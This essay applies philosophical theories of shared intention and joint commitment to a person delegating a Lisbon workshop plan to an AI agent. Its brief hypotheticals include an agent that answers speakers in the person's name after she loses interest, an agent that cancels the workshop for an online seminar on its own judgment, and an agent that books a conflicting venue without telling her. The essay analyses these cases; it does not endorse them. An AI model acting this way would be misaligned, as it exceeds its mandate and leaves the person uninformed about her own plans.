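# Shared Intention and Joint Commitment Between People and the AI Agents They Delegate To

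## Delegating a partial plan to an AI agent

Shared intention distinguishes people acting together from individuals acting side by side. Two friends painting a house together have a shared intention, while two neighbours who happen to paint their own houses on the same Saturday do not. Philosophers and computer scientists developed the main theories of shared intention around 1990, mostly with small groups in mind, such as people playing a duet, taking a walk together or driving in a convoy.

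The same issue arises when a person delegates a task to an AI agent, though the pair is more unusual. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to take many steps toward a goal and chooses some of those steps itself. Its principal is the person who gives it the task and on whose behalf it acts. Often the agent drafts a plan, the principal approves it, and the agent carries it out, filling in details and changing some along the way. The principal may well then call it "our plan". Is the plan shared in any sense that matters? If so, must each keep its part compatible with the other's and tell the other when something changes?

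In a hypothetical example, Ana wants to hold a two-day workshop in Lisbon. Her AI agent proposes a plan for 20 people on 10 and 11 June, costing at most €6,000. The agent will book the venue and catering, and Ana will invite the speakers and book a hotel within walking distance of the venue. Ana approves the plan.

She has approved only a partial plan for the workshop. It settles some matters and leaves others, such as the venue, menu, speakers and hotel, for later.

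### Why plans have gaps

Michael Bratman, a Stanford philosopher who has studied planning for decades, begins *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) by asking why people form intentions about the future when they could simply decide each thing as it comes up. One reason he gives is that thinking takes time and effort, so it helps to do some of it early. The other is that people need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves.

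A plan need not settle every detail. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman imagines planning to visit his sister in Boston next month. The plan is definite enough that he starts looking for an airline ticket, but it leaves open how he will get from the airport to her house. He has limited capacity to work out such details in advance, and this far ahead he knows too little for most of them to be worth working out.

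Leaving a gap in a plan can also keep it compatible with the agent's other plans. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) applied the theory to machines in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, which specified how an artificial agent with limited computing time might reason with plans. Their agent decides to buy a book and postpones the question of how to pay. If it also plans to spend all its cash at lunch, the two plans are compatible because it could buy the book with a credit card. The plans would conflict if the agent then decided to pay for the book in cash.

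Ana's plan is also partial. When she approved it, it allowed any suitable venue and any hotel near it, and each booking narrows the options for the others. Bratman's traveller leaves the airport transfer open because he trusts himself to settle it in time. Ana, however, leaves the venue for the agent to settle, and the agent leaves the hotel to her. With delegation, two planners fill in the same plan, so their choices can conflict.

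### What an intention does

People often want things they know they cannot have together, without being irrational, but intentions are subject to stricter norms. According to Bratman's *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (2008), a person's intentions should be consistent with one another and with the person's beliefs, the person should decide in good time how to carry them out, and the intentions should be somewhat stable.

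Bratman's 1992 paper applies these norms to a trip home. He intends to fly to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he needs to decide how to get from the hotel to the airport. The afternoon limousine would get him there, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, which rules out the limousine before he weighs any options. A cab and a bus both fit his plans, so he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost. His prior intentions determine which options are relevant to his problem and which of those are admissible, but they play no part in this final comparison.

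We can leave open for now whether an AI agent has intentions in the full sense and assume that its plans function as Bratman describes. The approved plan then sets Ana's agent the problem of finding a room for 20 people in Lisbon on two particular days. It filters out a hall that is free only in July, along with anything that would push the total past €6,000. It also keeps the agent from repeatedly reconsidering whether Porto would be better.

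Bratman holds that this resistance to reconsidering a plan has limits. A person who comes to believe they cannot do what they planned has to reconsider, because nobody can rationally intend what they believe to be impossible. If they learn of one more reason in favour of the plan, they need not reconsider. Other cases fall between these two. Suppose the person has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds at the door that the tickets cost more than expected, though they have the money. Often they need not reopen the decision, because rethinking takes time and they have made other plans based on the old one. It can be reasonable to watch the play even if a fresh look would have favoured the concert.

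The designer of an AI agent has to decide when it should reconsider its plan. Bratman and colleagues describe a robot, Rosie, that arrives to replace the picture tube in a faulty computer terminal and finds that someone has turned the contrast off. Turning it up conflicts with the plan to replace the tube, but it saves so much that Rosie should reconsider. If Rosie finds instead that the old tube is repairable, and that repair is only slightly better than replacement, the benefit may not justify the time spent deliberating. The design therefore includes a "filter override", a set of conditions under which the robot considers an option even though it conflicts with the current plan. No setting is perfect, because stricter conditions reduce pointless reconsideration but make the robot miss more worthwhile changes, while looser conditions do the reverse.

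Rosie, a robot, has to trade its thinking time against the quality of its repairs. Ana's agent faces a harder trade-off, because pressing on without reconsidering saves the agent's time but may take up Ana's.

### Side by side is not together

The discussion so far concerns one planner at a time. Two planners who take account of each other are not necessarily acting jointly. In *Mutual Recognition, Common Knowledge, and Joint Attention* (2007), Margaret Gilbert, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, describes two women who find themselves walking next to each other on a pavement. They exchange no word or gesture, but their awareness of each other is what Gilbert calls common knowledge. This means roughly that each has enough evidence to be sure of it, enough to be sure that the other has such evidence, and so on, though nobody has to think through the whole series. When the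 faster woman draws ahead, she isn't abandoning the other, because their walking side by side was not a joint action.

Bratman imagines two people walking together down Fifth Avenue while a third, the Stranger, happens to walk beside them. All three keep a similar pace and avoid collisions. Each may be doing what best serves his own ends given what the others are doing, and this may be common knowledge among them. Game theorists would call that an equilibrium. But it holds between each companion and the Stranger just as it holds between the companions, so it cannot be what makes the companions' walk a joint one.

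An onlooker cannot always tell from people's behaviour whether they are acting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes a case from the philosopher John Searle in which people scattered about a park run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. In a second version, the same people make the same movements, but as dancers performing a piece set in that park. Searle locates the difference in what the dancers intend. Most later work also looks for it in people's intentions, though some philosophers doubt that it has to be a difference in people's minds.

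Drivers on an ordinary road coordinate through signs and rules, but Cohen and Levesque (1991) say in *Teamwork* that this does not make them a team. Drivers who decide to travel somewhere as a convoy are a team. Part of the difference, according to Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) in *On Acting Together*, is that members of a team must be aware of how the group effort as a whole is going and must care about it.

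An agent that reads Ana's calendar and books around her commitments may share an intention with her, like a driver in a convoy, or may only be adjusting to her plans, like a driver in ordinary traffic. Even if every booking fits, we can't tell which is true, because the Stranger's steps also fit without a shared intention.

### Goal, intention, obligation

It is easy to confuse three questions about Ana and her agent: whether they have the same goal, whether they share an intention to carry out the plan, and whether either owes the other anything. A yes to one does not automatically mean a yes to the next.

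In *Walking Together*, Gilbert (1990) argues that two people can openly have the same goal without acting together. In her example, Sue is walking along a road when Jack falls in beside her. Each wants the two of them to keep walking side by side, and this is common knowledge between them, perhaps because each has said so. If Jack then drifts ahead, he is being foolish, given what he wants, and perhaps inconsiderate. But Gilbert thinks the goal they both have doesn't by itself give Sue the standing to rebuke him, which she would have if they were out on a walk together. Similarly, when an agent's plan states an objective and Ana approves it, the two might have done no more than announce the same goal.

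Joint action may also not require the participants to have matching personal goals. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert imagines Marta and José walking to the bank together while each privately plans to abandon the trip halfway. Gilbert thinks getting to the bank can still be their collective goal.

Gilbert and Bratman disagree mainly about whether shared intention brings obligations with it. Gilbert's test for walking together assumes that it does. If Sue and Jack could deny owing each other anything without casting doubt on a description of what they are doing, that description is not yet one of walking together. Bratman thinks shared intention often comes with obligations but doesn't have to. Two admirers of Ayn Rand, the novelist who preached self-interest, could sing a duet after telling each other "no obligations". If one stopped mid-song, the other might be surprised but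 would not have been entitled to the rest of the duet. Where people who act together do owe each other something, Bratman usually traces it to familiar moral sources such as promises, assurances and reliance.

Those sources can also operate without any shared intention. In the version where Jack and Sue are not walking together, Gilbert allows that Jack might still complain that Sue should have realised he was relying on her. She treats this as a moral complaint, distinct from the more peremptory one that a real walking companion could make. So even if Ana and her agent share no intention, someone might still owe her something.

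Three theories differ on what a common undertaking requires beyond a common goal. For Bratman, a shared intention consists of the ordinary intentions of each participant, suitably connected. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, two AI researchers, start from a team's commitment to a common goal, and Levesque and colleagues derive from that commitment the kinds of communication that team members will often need. Gilbert holds that people who act together have committed themselves as one to a goal, which gives each the standing to demand the others' cooperation.

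### The venue cancels

The agent books a venue and the catering. Ana invites the speakers for 10 and 11 June and books a hotel within walking distance of the venue. On the third day the venue cancels.

The agent finds two replacements. One is 40 minutes away, is available on the same dates, and would bring the total cost of the workshop to €5,800. The other is nearby but available only on 12 and 13 June.

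This is a fairly tractable problem for a single planner. The agent can no longer rationally intend to use the old venue, so it has to reconsider the venue but not the workshop itself. Bratman and colleagues treat the loss of a means this way: the larger plan now has a gap, and the agent looks for another means to fill it. Booking the venue on 12 and 13 June would conflict with the approved dates, so the filter removes that option unless an override restores it. The distant venue fits the dates, headcount and budget, so an individual planner who is reasoning well books it and moves on to the catering.

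Ana's hotel is then 40 minutes from her workshop.

The agent may know where the hotel is and still book a distant room, because beliefs and intentions constrain choice differently. On Bratman's account, someone who merely believes that something will happen can still choose an option that would prevent it, and then update the belief. Someone who intends it to happen is under rational pressure to rule that option out. If the agent merely predicts that the guests will walk from the hotel to the venue, it can book the distant room and correct its prediction. But if it intends a workshop that comes about through both Ana's bookings and its own, it should filter its options by her hotel's location as well as by the dates and the budget.

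If the filter includes the hotel, though, it rules out both replacements. The distant venue is too far to walk to from the hotel Ana booked, and the nearby one conflicts with the dates on the invitations she sent. Someone has to give up an existing part of the plan, and the parts at risk are mostly Ana's. The approved text does not rank keeping the dates above keeping the venue within walking distance.

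The agent could book the distant venue now and tell Ana later, or it could ask her first and risk losing both rooms. Ana could cause the same trouble by moving the hotel across town without telling the agent. If the agent books without telling her, and she learns of the 40 minutes from a guest on the morning of 10 June, has it failed to do something it owed her, or has she just had poor service from a tool?

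## Bratman's conditions for sharing an intention

Whether the agent let Ana down by booking a room 40 minutes from her hotel depends partly on what the two of them intended. In his 2022 lecture, Bratman argues that five conditions, which he illustrates with a trip to Boston, are together enough for two people to share an intention. We can apply them to Ana and her agent if we keep assuming that the agent's plans work the way intentions do. We also have to set aside Ana's power to overrule the agent, because Bratman limits his theory to small groups in which nobody has authority over the others.

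### The five conditions

First, each person has to intend that the two of them travel to Boston. Intending to go oneself and expecting the other to go too isn't enough. Bratman uses "travel together" in a thin sense, which two strangers on the same plane would also satisfy. If the phrase already meant a shared activity, he would be explaining shared intention in terms of itself. Ana's agent would have to intend that the workshop take place, including her part in it. An agent that intends only to complete its own bookings doesn't meet this condition.

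The two intentions must also interlock, meaning that each person intends the trip to come about partly through the other's intention to make it. This rules out throwing the other person into the trunk of a car. In his 2008 paper, Bratman imagines two people who each plan to take the other for a walk by twisting his arm. Each could say "we are going for a walk", in what Bratman calls the mafia sense, without their sharing an intention. Suppose Ana loses interest in the workshop and her agent keeps it alive by answering the speakers in her name. The agent still intends the workshop to happen, but no longer through her intention.

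People whose intentions interlock can still trick each other about the details. In another case from the 2008 paper, two people both intend to go to New York together, but one plans to trick the other, who wants to drive, into taking the train. Bratman therefore requires each to intend that the activity proceed through meshing sub-plans and mutual responsiveness. A sub-plan is one party's plan for carrying out the joint activity or their part in it, and sub-plans mesh, roughly, when they are compatible. Mutual responsiveness means that each adjusts plans and actions to the other's in ways that keep the joint activity on course. This responsiveness must serve an end that both intend, which rules out two soldiers fighting to the death, although they also respond closely to each other. According to *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, a discussion of Bratman's 2014 book, the book derives the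 demand for mesh from the demand for responsiveness.

Few people setting off for Boston have thoughts this elaborate. Bratman replies that the conscious thought may simply be that we do this together. The rest can be implicit in a person's dispositions, such as a tendency to think "oh darn it!" when they notice they have failed to support the other's part.

The next condition, persistence interdependence, is that each person's intention will last, other things equal, if and only if the other's does. Bratman (2014), in the slides for his Routledge Lecture, gives three grounds for this interdependence. Romeo and Juliet depend on each other because neither wants to act alone, and piano movers do because neither can move the piano alone. People who have exchanged assurances may depend on each other because they are obliged to continue. Ana and her agent are closest to the piano movers, though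 Ana could book a room herself if she had to.

Bratman also uses this interdependence to explain how a traveller can intend a joint trip when she controls only one of the two people who have to get on the plane. Her intention helps to sustain her companion's, and the two intentions together tend to produce the trip, so she can be fairly confident that it will happen if she goes on intending it. Her companion can reason in the same way, and each still controls their own intention. Only the persistence of the intentions has to be interdependent, because if neither person could start intending until the other had, they might never start.

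Finally, all this must be largely out in the open, so that each person can learn of the other's intentions from evidence. People often go on to plan the details together, and to do that they need to know that they share an intention.

### Enough, but perhaps not required

Bratman's earlier account, in *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992), required more. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists its three features as mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. The first two remain in the 2022 conditions, but mutual support is no longer listed separately. Even in 1992, Bratman weakened it to what he called minimal cooperative stability, a commitment to help in at least some relevant circumstances. One difficulty, as Hoffman describes it, was that people sometimes offer support only in exchange for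 getting their own sub-plans carried out. By 2008, Bratman was deriving a disposition to help from the other conditions.

The lecture notes *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action* report that Bratman offered the conditions in 1992 as individually necessary and jointly sufficient, but in 1997 claimed only that they were sufficient, allowing that shared intention might take several forms. Sufficiency is enough for his purpose, because one adequate construction would show that people who can plan their own lives need nothing fundamentally new in order to act together.

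So if Ana and her agent fail one of the conditions, they may still share an intention of some other form, but someone would have to show that it serves the same functions. Bratman thinks a shared intention coordinates people's actions, coordinates their planning and gives them a framework for bargaining. The same notes give the example of two people cooking dinner, who bring complementary ingredients, prepare them in the right order, and argue about what to cook on the assumption that they are cooking it together. Bratman's theory leaves open the possibility that an AI agent could do all of this by some unfamiliar mechanism.

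The conditions may also not be sufficient. *Joint Action Lecture 03*, from a philosophy course, describes two bitter rivals handcuffed to the steering wheel of a moving car, neither strong enough to choose its course alone. One wants them both dead and plans to force the other at gunpoint to help drive over a cliff. She loses the gun, then realises she doesn't need it, because her rival has the same intention. Each now intends that they drive over the cliff and intends to do it by way of the other's intention, yet they hardly seem to be acting together.

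The lecturer once thought this was a counterexample but is now unsure. The lecture uses a shorter list of conditions from 1993, which omits persistence interdependence. Adding that condition doesn't obviously help, because once the gun is gone, neither rival can get the car over the cliff without the other.

A companion case in the lecture suggests what might be missing. Two people tilt a table with a ball rolling on it, each controlling one axis. One intends that they make the ball hit a red square, the other that they make it hit a blue cross, and each relies on the other's intention. They don't share an intention, because they intend different things. Two other people have the same target, but neither makes any use of that fact. According to the lecture, this pair is no more acting together than the first, because each still treats the other's intentions merely as obstacles to work around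 or opportunities to exploit.

An AI agent might treat Ana's hotel in this way, as one more constraint alongside the price cap. Its bookings would fit hers, but if the objection succeeds, that would not be enough for a shared intention, even if the agent also met Bratman's other conditions.

### When sub-plans mesh

In the 2014 book, as *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action* quotes it, sub-plans mesh when it is possible to carry them all out successfully together. We can write this with sets. Let J be the set of possible courses of events in which the joint activity comes off. Let A be the set of courses that carry out Ana's sub-plan, and B the set of courses that carry out the agent's. The two sub-plans mesh when the three sets have at least one member in common:

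J ∩ A ∩ B ≠ ∅

Suppose an early draft of the plan for the Lisbon workshop allows either of two venues, a library or a guild hall, on either 10–11 June or 12–13 June. The agent, which handles the venue and catering, finds that the guild hall would exceed the budget on 12–13 June, so its sub-plan excludes the guild hall on those dates. Ana finds that the only hotel near the library is full on 10–11 June, so her sub-plan excludes the library on those dates.

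Their sub-plans now mesh because two combinations of venue and dates suit both Ana and the agent. The sub-plans still don't match, since only the agent would accept the library on the earlier dates and only Ana would accept the guild hall on the later dates.

The agent then hires a caterer who can work only on 10–11 June. The same afternoon, Ana pays for rooms at the hotel near the library, which has vacancies only on 12–13 June, and neither tells the other.

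| Venue and dates | Agent's sub-plan at first | Ana's sub-plan at first | Agent's, after hiring the caterer | Ana's, after paying for the hotel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library, 10–11 June | Allows | Excludes | Allows | Excludes |
| Library, 12–13 June | Allows | Allows | Excludes | Allows |
| Guild hall, 10–11 June | Allows | Allows | Allows | Excludes |
| Guild hall, 12–13 June | Excludes | Allows | Excludes | Excludes |

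No combination of venue and dates now fits both decisions. The guild hall would still have worked on the earlier dates if only the agent had acted, and the library on the later dates if only Ana had. Each made a reasonable choice within their own sub-plan, one about catering and the other about beds, but together the choices make the workshop impossible unless someone cancels something.

Success wasn't guaranteed even while the sub-plans meshed, because the agent's sub-plan allowed it to book the library for 10–11 June. This is one reason for Bratman to require that each party intend the sub-plans to mesh, and not just that they happen to mesh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another reason. If two people's sub-plans meshed by accident, and neither would do anything to restore the mesh if it broke down, their attitude would not be cooperative.

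People can share an intention before their sub-plans mesh. Suppose two people intend to paint a house together, but one wants it green all over and the other wants it purple. On Bratman's view, an intention that their sub-plans mesh can frame the bargaining by which they settle this conflict. They don't need to agree on why they are painting. One may hate the old colour and the other the mildew.

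When the venue cancels in the main version of the story, the sub-plans no longer mesh, even though neither party has changed its own. The cancellation rules out the course of events they were both relying on, and neither replacement room fits what Ana has arranged. There are two good repairs. Ana could change hotels while the agent books the distant room, or she could move the hotel nights and invitations to the later dates while the agent books the nearby room.

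Suppose, though, that each tries to accommodate the other without asking. The agent books the distant room to protect the dates on Ana's invitations. Ana, who has heard about the cancellation from the venue, moves everything to 12–13 June so that the agent can take the nearby room. Their sub-plans still don't mesh, because each has adjusted to a plan the other has just abandoned. Hoffman makes the related point about the 1992 account that mesh matters for keeping a joint activity going when circumstances change, as well as for getting it started. The example also shows why Bratman pairs mesh with mutual responsiveness.

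### Four kinds of change

We can use Bratman's conditions to sort what an AI agent does after a person approves a plan and before the agent completes it, though Bratman doesn't classify the changes a partner might make to a plan.

Often the agent is only filling in details the plan left open. Ana approved a plan that didn't specify a menu, so an agent that chooses one is carrying out the plan. Most such choices are harmless, but the trouble with the caterer and the hotel came entirely from choices of this kind, so an agent can't assume it is safe to decide a detail just because nobody has settled it.

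At other times the agent changes the means, but its plans still mesh with Ana's. If the caterer falls ill and the agent hires another for the same days at the same price, everything Ana has arranged still works.

Booking the distant room changes the means so that the agent's subplans no longer mesh with Ana's. The agent still intends the workshop, and the booking respects the terms Ana approved. To notice the conflict, the agent has to check what she has done since approving them.

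The agent might also replace the goal, say by deciding that an online seminar would serve everyone better and cancelling the workshop. It has then stopped intending the activity that the sub-plans were for, so whether they mesh no longer matters. If the two intentions are persistence interdependent, then once Ana finds out she will, other things equal, stop intending that the two of them put on the workshop.

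Where a change of means ends and a change of goal begins depends on how we describe the joint activity. If Ana and the agent intend a workshop on 10 and 11 June, then moving it to the 12th replaces the goal. If they intend a workshop in Lisbon in June, the same move only changes the means, though it still conflicts with the invitations. The approved plan lists the dates without saying which reading is right. An agent could make almost any replacement look like a change of means by describing the goal broadly enough, since "bringing researchers together" covers the online seminar too. For Bratman's purposes, the description that counts is the one under which both parties intend the activity, so the agent can't settle it alone. (When a partner has to report a change is a further matter, on which Cohen and Levesque have more to say.)

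### Where the pressure to mesh and to help comes from

The norms of consistency and means-end coherence apply to a single planner. Bratman derives demands between people from these norms by making each person's partner part of what that person intends.

Suppose the agent intends that the workshop take place by way of Ana's intention, mutual responsiveness and meshing sub-plans. Ana's part is then included in what the agent intends, so the agent can't consistently choose the distant room as long as she keeps the same hotel.

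Means-end coherence requires the agent to settle in good time on the means to what it intends. If Ana can't choose a hotel until she has the venue's address, then sending her the address is a means to something the agent intends, so the agent is under rational pressure to send it. In Bratman's example, a traveller who knows that her companion can't manage the luggage is under the same kind of pressure to help carry it. For the same reason, an agent that doesn't know where Ana's hotel is has reason to ask, since it can hardly make its booking fit hers without knowing.

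Because of persistence interdependence, the agent can expect Ana to keep her intention for as long as it keeps its own. It therefore has no good reason to plan as though she will drop out, and has to work with her and her plans.

None of this applies to an agent that merely expects Ana to find a hotel. Someone with that attitude, in a description Bratman borrows from Nicholas Bardsley, treats the other person's contribution as a precondition to which they add the "finishing touch". Bratman claims only that people who share an intention will normally be disposed to help each other to some extent, when the other needs it and the burden isn't too great. He allows that in some marginal cases a person might intend the joint activity and still find any help too burdensome to give. The pressure to mesh applies to both Ana and the agent. Either could restore mesh by changing a booking, and the pressure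 doesn't determine which of them should.

The philosopher Abraham Roth resists this derivation. He agrees that people acting together are under rational pressure to fit their plans to each other's, but resists explaining that pressure through a "bridge intention", the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's term for an intention that connects one person's plans to another's. The disagreement matters for delegation because, on Bratman's account, Ana's hotel constrains the agent's reasoning only through the agent's intention that their sub-plans mesh. An agent that never had that intention could ignore the hotel without being irrational. An agent that did have it would be under some pressure to keep it, since intentions should be stable, but if it gave the intention up, it would no longer be under pressure to mesh its plans with Ana's.

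### Irrational, but not by itself a wrong

Suppose the agent does share the intention, knows where Ana's hotel is, and books the distant room anyway, with no plan to change her hotel. Bratman would call the agent "criticizably irrational", other things equal. He would say the same of a traveller who shares an intention to go to Boston and knowingly doesn't get on the plane. But he doesn't think it follows that either has violated an obligation to their partner.

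His reason is that the two criticisms rest on different premises. Anyone who makes plans is already subject to norms of consistency and coherence, and calling the agent irrational requires only those norms and a description of what it intended. To say that it wronged Ana, we need a norm about what people owe each other, and we have to defend that norm separately.

Bratman doubts that any such norm covers every shared intention. Two people might walk together for only a moment, or one might have coerced or deceived the other into taking part. People can also share an intention to do something terrible. In the 2008 paper, Bratman imagines someone engaged in ethnic cleansing who insists that his partner may not quit without permission. He suggests that some claims like this are "bluff", a word he borrows from the philosopher Bernard Williams. The singers who follow Ayn Rand and agree on "no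 obligations" are a gentler case. Bratman credits Daniel Markovits with comparing them to American employment at will, under which either side can generally end the job at any time. Such employment is closer to delegation than a duet is, and people employed on those terms still work together.

Bratman's other argument is that we can explain coordination without appealing to obligations, or even to beliefs about them. A cellist in a string quartet keeps in time with the viola because she intends that they play the piece through meshing sub-plans and mutual responsiveness, and the violist has the same intention. These intentions, together with a great deal of skill and the fact that all this is out in the open, explain how the quartet stays together, even if the players think they owe each other nothing. Bratman concludes that obligations between partners, though common and important, are separable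 from the structure of shared intention.

The players in the quartet may well owe each other something, as Bratman allows, but the example shows that obligations needn't be part of what explains their coordination. This supports separating shared intention from obligation only if shared intention is whatever explains the coordination. Gilbert has little reason to accept that condition, because she starts from what people who act together can demand of each other.

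Even if Bratman is right, Ana may have a complaint based on reliance, one of the ordinary moral sources of obligation he accepts. If the agent told her the venue was settled and she could book a hotel near it, it deliberately got her to rely on its booking. Someone would still have to argue that this creates an obligation, and that the obligation binds the agent rather than whoever built or deployed it.

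## Cohen and Levesque's joint goals and the duty to report

On Bratman's account, Ana's agent has reason to send her the venue's address if she needs it to choose a hotel. That reason depends on what she still has to do, so it gives no general rule for when one partner must tell the other that something has changed. Levesque and colleagues derive such a rule from a definition of joint commitment, which they reach by asking how a two-car convoy can break up.

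### Why two good intentions don't make a convoy

One driver leads and the other follows until the follower knows his way home. Both intend this, and they mutually believe that they both do, meaning that each believes it, believes that the other believes it, and so on. Each will do his part as long as the other does. According to Levesque and colleagues, this is essentially how Tuomela and Miller, and Grosz and Sidner, had modelled joint intention.

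Suppose the leader realises that she doesn't know where the follower lives. She can't rationally keep a goal she believes is impossible, so she drops it, and nothing in the arrangement stops her from speeding away. Or suppose the follower recognises the road. He has what he wanted, so he can pull over and leave the leader wondering what happened to him.

The convoy can also break up when neither driver has learned anything of the kind, because the possibility that one of them has is enough to cause trouble. If the leader makes a turn, the follower may wrongly conclude that she is lost and make other plans. If the follower stops with engine trouble, the leader may assume that he knows the way by now. Even if each would wait for the other, the follower may be afraid to stop because he can't tell how the leader will interpret it.

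Software teams have failed in similar ways. Milind Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997) describes simulated helicopter pilots that coordinated through plans written in advance for particular situations. In one run, the commander stopped fighting and flew home, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside and the others waited indefinitely for its report.

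### Persistent goals, alone and together

Levesque and colleagues begin with a single person's commitment. Write BEL(x, p) for "x believes p" and GOAL(x, p) for "x has p as a goal". ◇p means that p is true now or will be at some point, □p that p is true from now on, and ¬p that p is false. UNTIL(a, b) means that b stays true until a becomes true. Then x has a persistent goal that p, relative to a reason q, when

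PGOAL(x, p, q) = BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ UNTIL(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q), GOAL(x, ◇p))

In words, x believes that p is false, wants it to become true, and keeps wanting this until x believes that p has come true, that it never will, or that the reason q no longer holds. The paper calls such a person "fanatically" committed. Finding something better to do doesn't justify giving up unless q covers it, so an agent with a persistent goal to hold Ana's workshop can't drop it just because an online seminar looks more attractive.

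The obvious way to extend this to two people is to treat them as a single agent and replace belief with mutual belief, written MB(x, y, p). The pair would then be jointly committed to p when they mutually believe that p is false and that both want it to be true. They would also have to keep mutually believing that both want this until they mutually believe that p has come true, that it never will, or that q no longer holds.

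This definition fails, for a reason the paper credits to Henry Kautz. Suppose only the leader learns that the trip is impossible. She has to drop the goal, so the two no longer mutually believe that both want it. But the definition requires that belief to last until they mutually believe the trip is impossible, and the follower doesn't believe this yet. So by this definition, they never had a joint commitment.

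A person who discovers that a goal is impossible knows enough to give it up. When two people share the goal, they may not know enough to give it up together, because only one of them has made the discovery. Letting both drop the goal whenever mutual belief lapses wouldn't fix this, because any doubt either had about the other would then dissolve the agreement, as happened with the convoy.

The solution is to weaken what each partner can count on from the other. In the paper's terms, x has a weak goal that p, relative to y, when one of three things is true:

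WG(x, y, p) = [¬BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p)]
∨ [BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, p))]
∨ [BEL(x, □¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, □¬p))]

So x either wants p to come about, or believes that it has and wants both to know, or believes that it never will and wants both to know. Write MG(x, y, p) for the mutual belief that both have p as an ordinary goal, and WMG(x, y, p) for the mutual belief that both have it as a weak goal. The joint persistent goal is then

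JPG(x, y, p, q) = MB(x, y, ¬p) ∧ MG(x, y, p) ∧ UNTIL(MB(x, y, p) ∨ MB(x, y, □¬p) ∨ MB(x, y, ¬q), WMG(x, y, p))

Both agents start with p as an ordinary goal. After that, each can assume only that the other either still has that goal or is trying to tell them why it has ended.

### What a private discovery leaves behind

Levesque and colleagues prove five theorems about this definition. If x and y are the same person, a joint persistent goal reduces to an ordinary persistent goal. If they are different people, each has a persistent goal that p. To see why, suppose that the follower later believes neither that the convoy has done its job nor that it can't. There is then no mutual belief that would end the commitment, so he must still have the weak goal. The two reporting cases don't apply to him, so he must still want the convoy itself. He can't give up merely because he suspects the leader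 has.

The duty to report follows from the next two theorems. Suppose the leader privately discovers that the convoy is impossible. She drops it as a goal, and the joint persistent goal ends, but the UNTIL clause still requires her to have the weak goal. She can now have the weak goal only by wanting both drivers to mutually believe that the convoy is impossible, so bringing about that mutual belief becomes her new persistent goal. The other theorem gives the same result if she privately discovers that the goal has been achieved. Both theorems assume that she won't change her mind about what she has discovered.

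The last theorem applies this to the follower who recognises his road. He can't just go home, because he is still committed to making it mutually believed that he knows the way, for example by signalling. According to the paper, this also explains why contracts usually have concrete deliverables, since each party has to be able to show the other that the work is done.

Levesque and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to keep working toward a goal your partner may already know is hopeless, because your partner is committed to telling you. They add that if you both quit at the first suspicion, the project collapses even when nothing is wrong. In the abstract of their 1991 paper, Cohen and Levesque describe this as accepting some overhead in return for protection against failures and misunderstandings.

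Cohen and Levesque's definition of a joint persistent goal requires a good deal of trust. It isn't met if either party doubts the other's goals, even if the one being doubted thinks it is. If Ana approves the plan while wondering whether her agent will stick to it, the two have no joint persistent goal.

### An approved goal and an approved list of steps

Suppose that Ana does trust her agent and that her approval creates a joint commitment. Tambe describes a protocol for forming such commitments, in which one party requests a commitment and the others confirm it. The requester must report changes even before the others answer. So an agent that submits its plan on Monday and learns on Tuesday that Lisbon has no rooms left must tell Ana, even if she hasn't yet replied.

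How much the agent must report after Ana approves depends on what she approved. Let p be the proposition that a workshop for 20 people takes place in Lisbon on 10 and 11 June for at most €6,000, and suppose Ana and the agent are jointly committed to p and to nothing more specific. When the venue cancels, the agent can still book the room 40 minutes away. The agent believes neither that p has come true nor that p never will, so neither reporting theorem applies. The definition of a joint persistent goal doesn't require the agent to tell Ana about the distant room.

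Suppose Ana approved a list of steps, including holding the workshop at the guild hall, and she and the agent are jointly committed to each step. When the hall cancels, the agent privately believes that this step will never be carried out. It therefore has to make the cancellation a mutual belief, even though the workshop can still take place. These conclusions are inferences from the definitions, since Levesque and colleagues don't derive a rule for changes of means.

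| What happens | Only the goal is joint | Each listed step is joint too |
|---|---|---|
| The guild hall cancels, but another room would do | No report | The hall is off |
| The listed caterer falls ill, and the agent hires another | No report | The caterer is out |
| The agent chooses a menu that the list left open | No report | No report |
| No suitable room is left on those dates | The workshop can't happen | The workshop can't happen, and the hall is off |

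Even with the longer list, the agent has to report only that the step has failed. It needn't name the replacement room or wait for Ana's consent unless the two are also jointly committed to choosing a replacement. Tambe builds such a commitment into STEAM, his program for coordinating software teams. When a team can no longer carry out a joint step, STEAM makes replanning a separate joint activity.

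Suppose the goal p also requires that guests can walk from the hotel to the venue. Ana's distant room doesn't make p impossible, because she could still change hotels, so the agent has no failure to report. But the agent is still committed to p, and if it can't change her booking itself, it needs her help. That gives it a practical reason to tell her, much like the one in Bratman's account. It would not have this reason if it could rebook her hotel without asking.

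Other theories directly address how partners will reach their goal. Tambe describes Nicholas Jennings's system for managing electricity transport, in which agents commit jointly to a goal and separately to a common recipe for reaching it. The SharedPlans theory of Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus also requires mutual belief in a common recipe, which may be partial. If one partner is responsible for a step, the others need to believe only that there is some way to do it. As on Bratman's account, an agent that intends Ana to do her part has reason to send her an address she needs.

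*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) describes an incident that shows what can go wrong when partners agree on the goal but lose track of the means. A dispatcher rerouted a flight from Dallas to Miami around a line of thunderstorms, with the approval of the captain and the first air traffic control centre. The next centre put the plane back on its original route. The captain accepted this because he assumed the centre knew about the weather, and the dispatcher, who was also handling about 30 other planes, didn't know about the change. The storms trapped the plane until it ran low on fuel, and the crew had to fly through the front to land.

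A joint commitment to the new route would have required someone to tell the dispatcher, but a joint commitment only to reaching Miami would not have, because the destination never changed.

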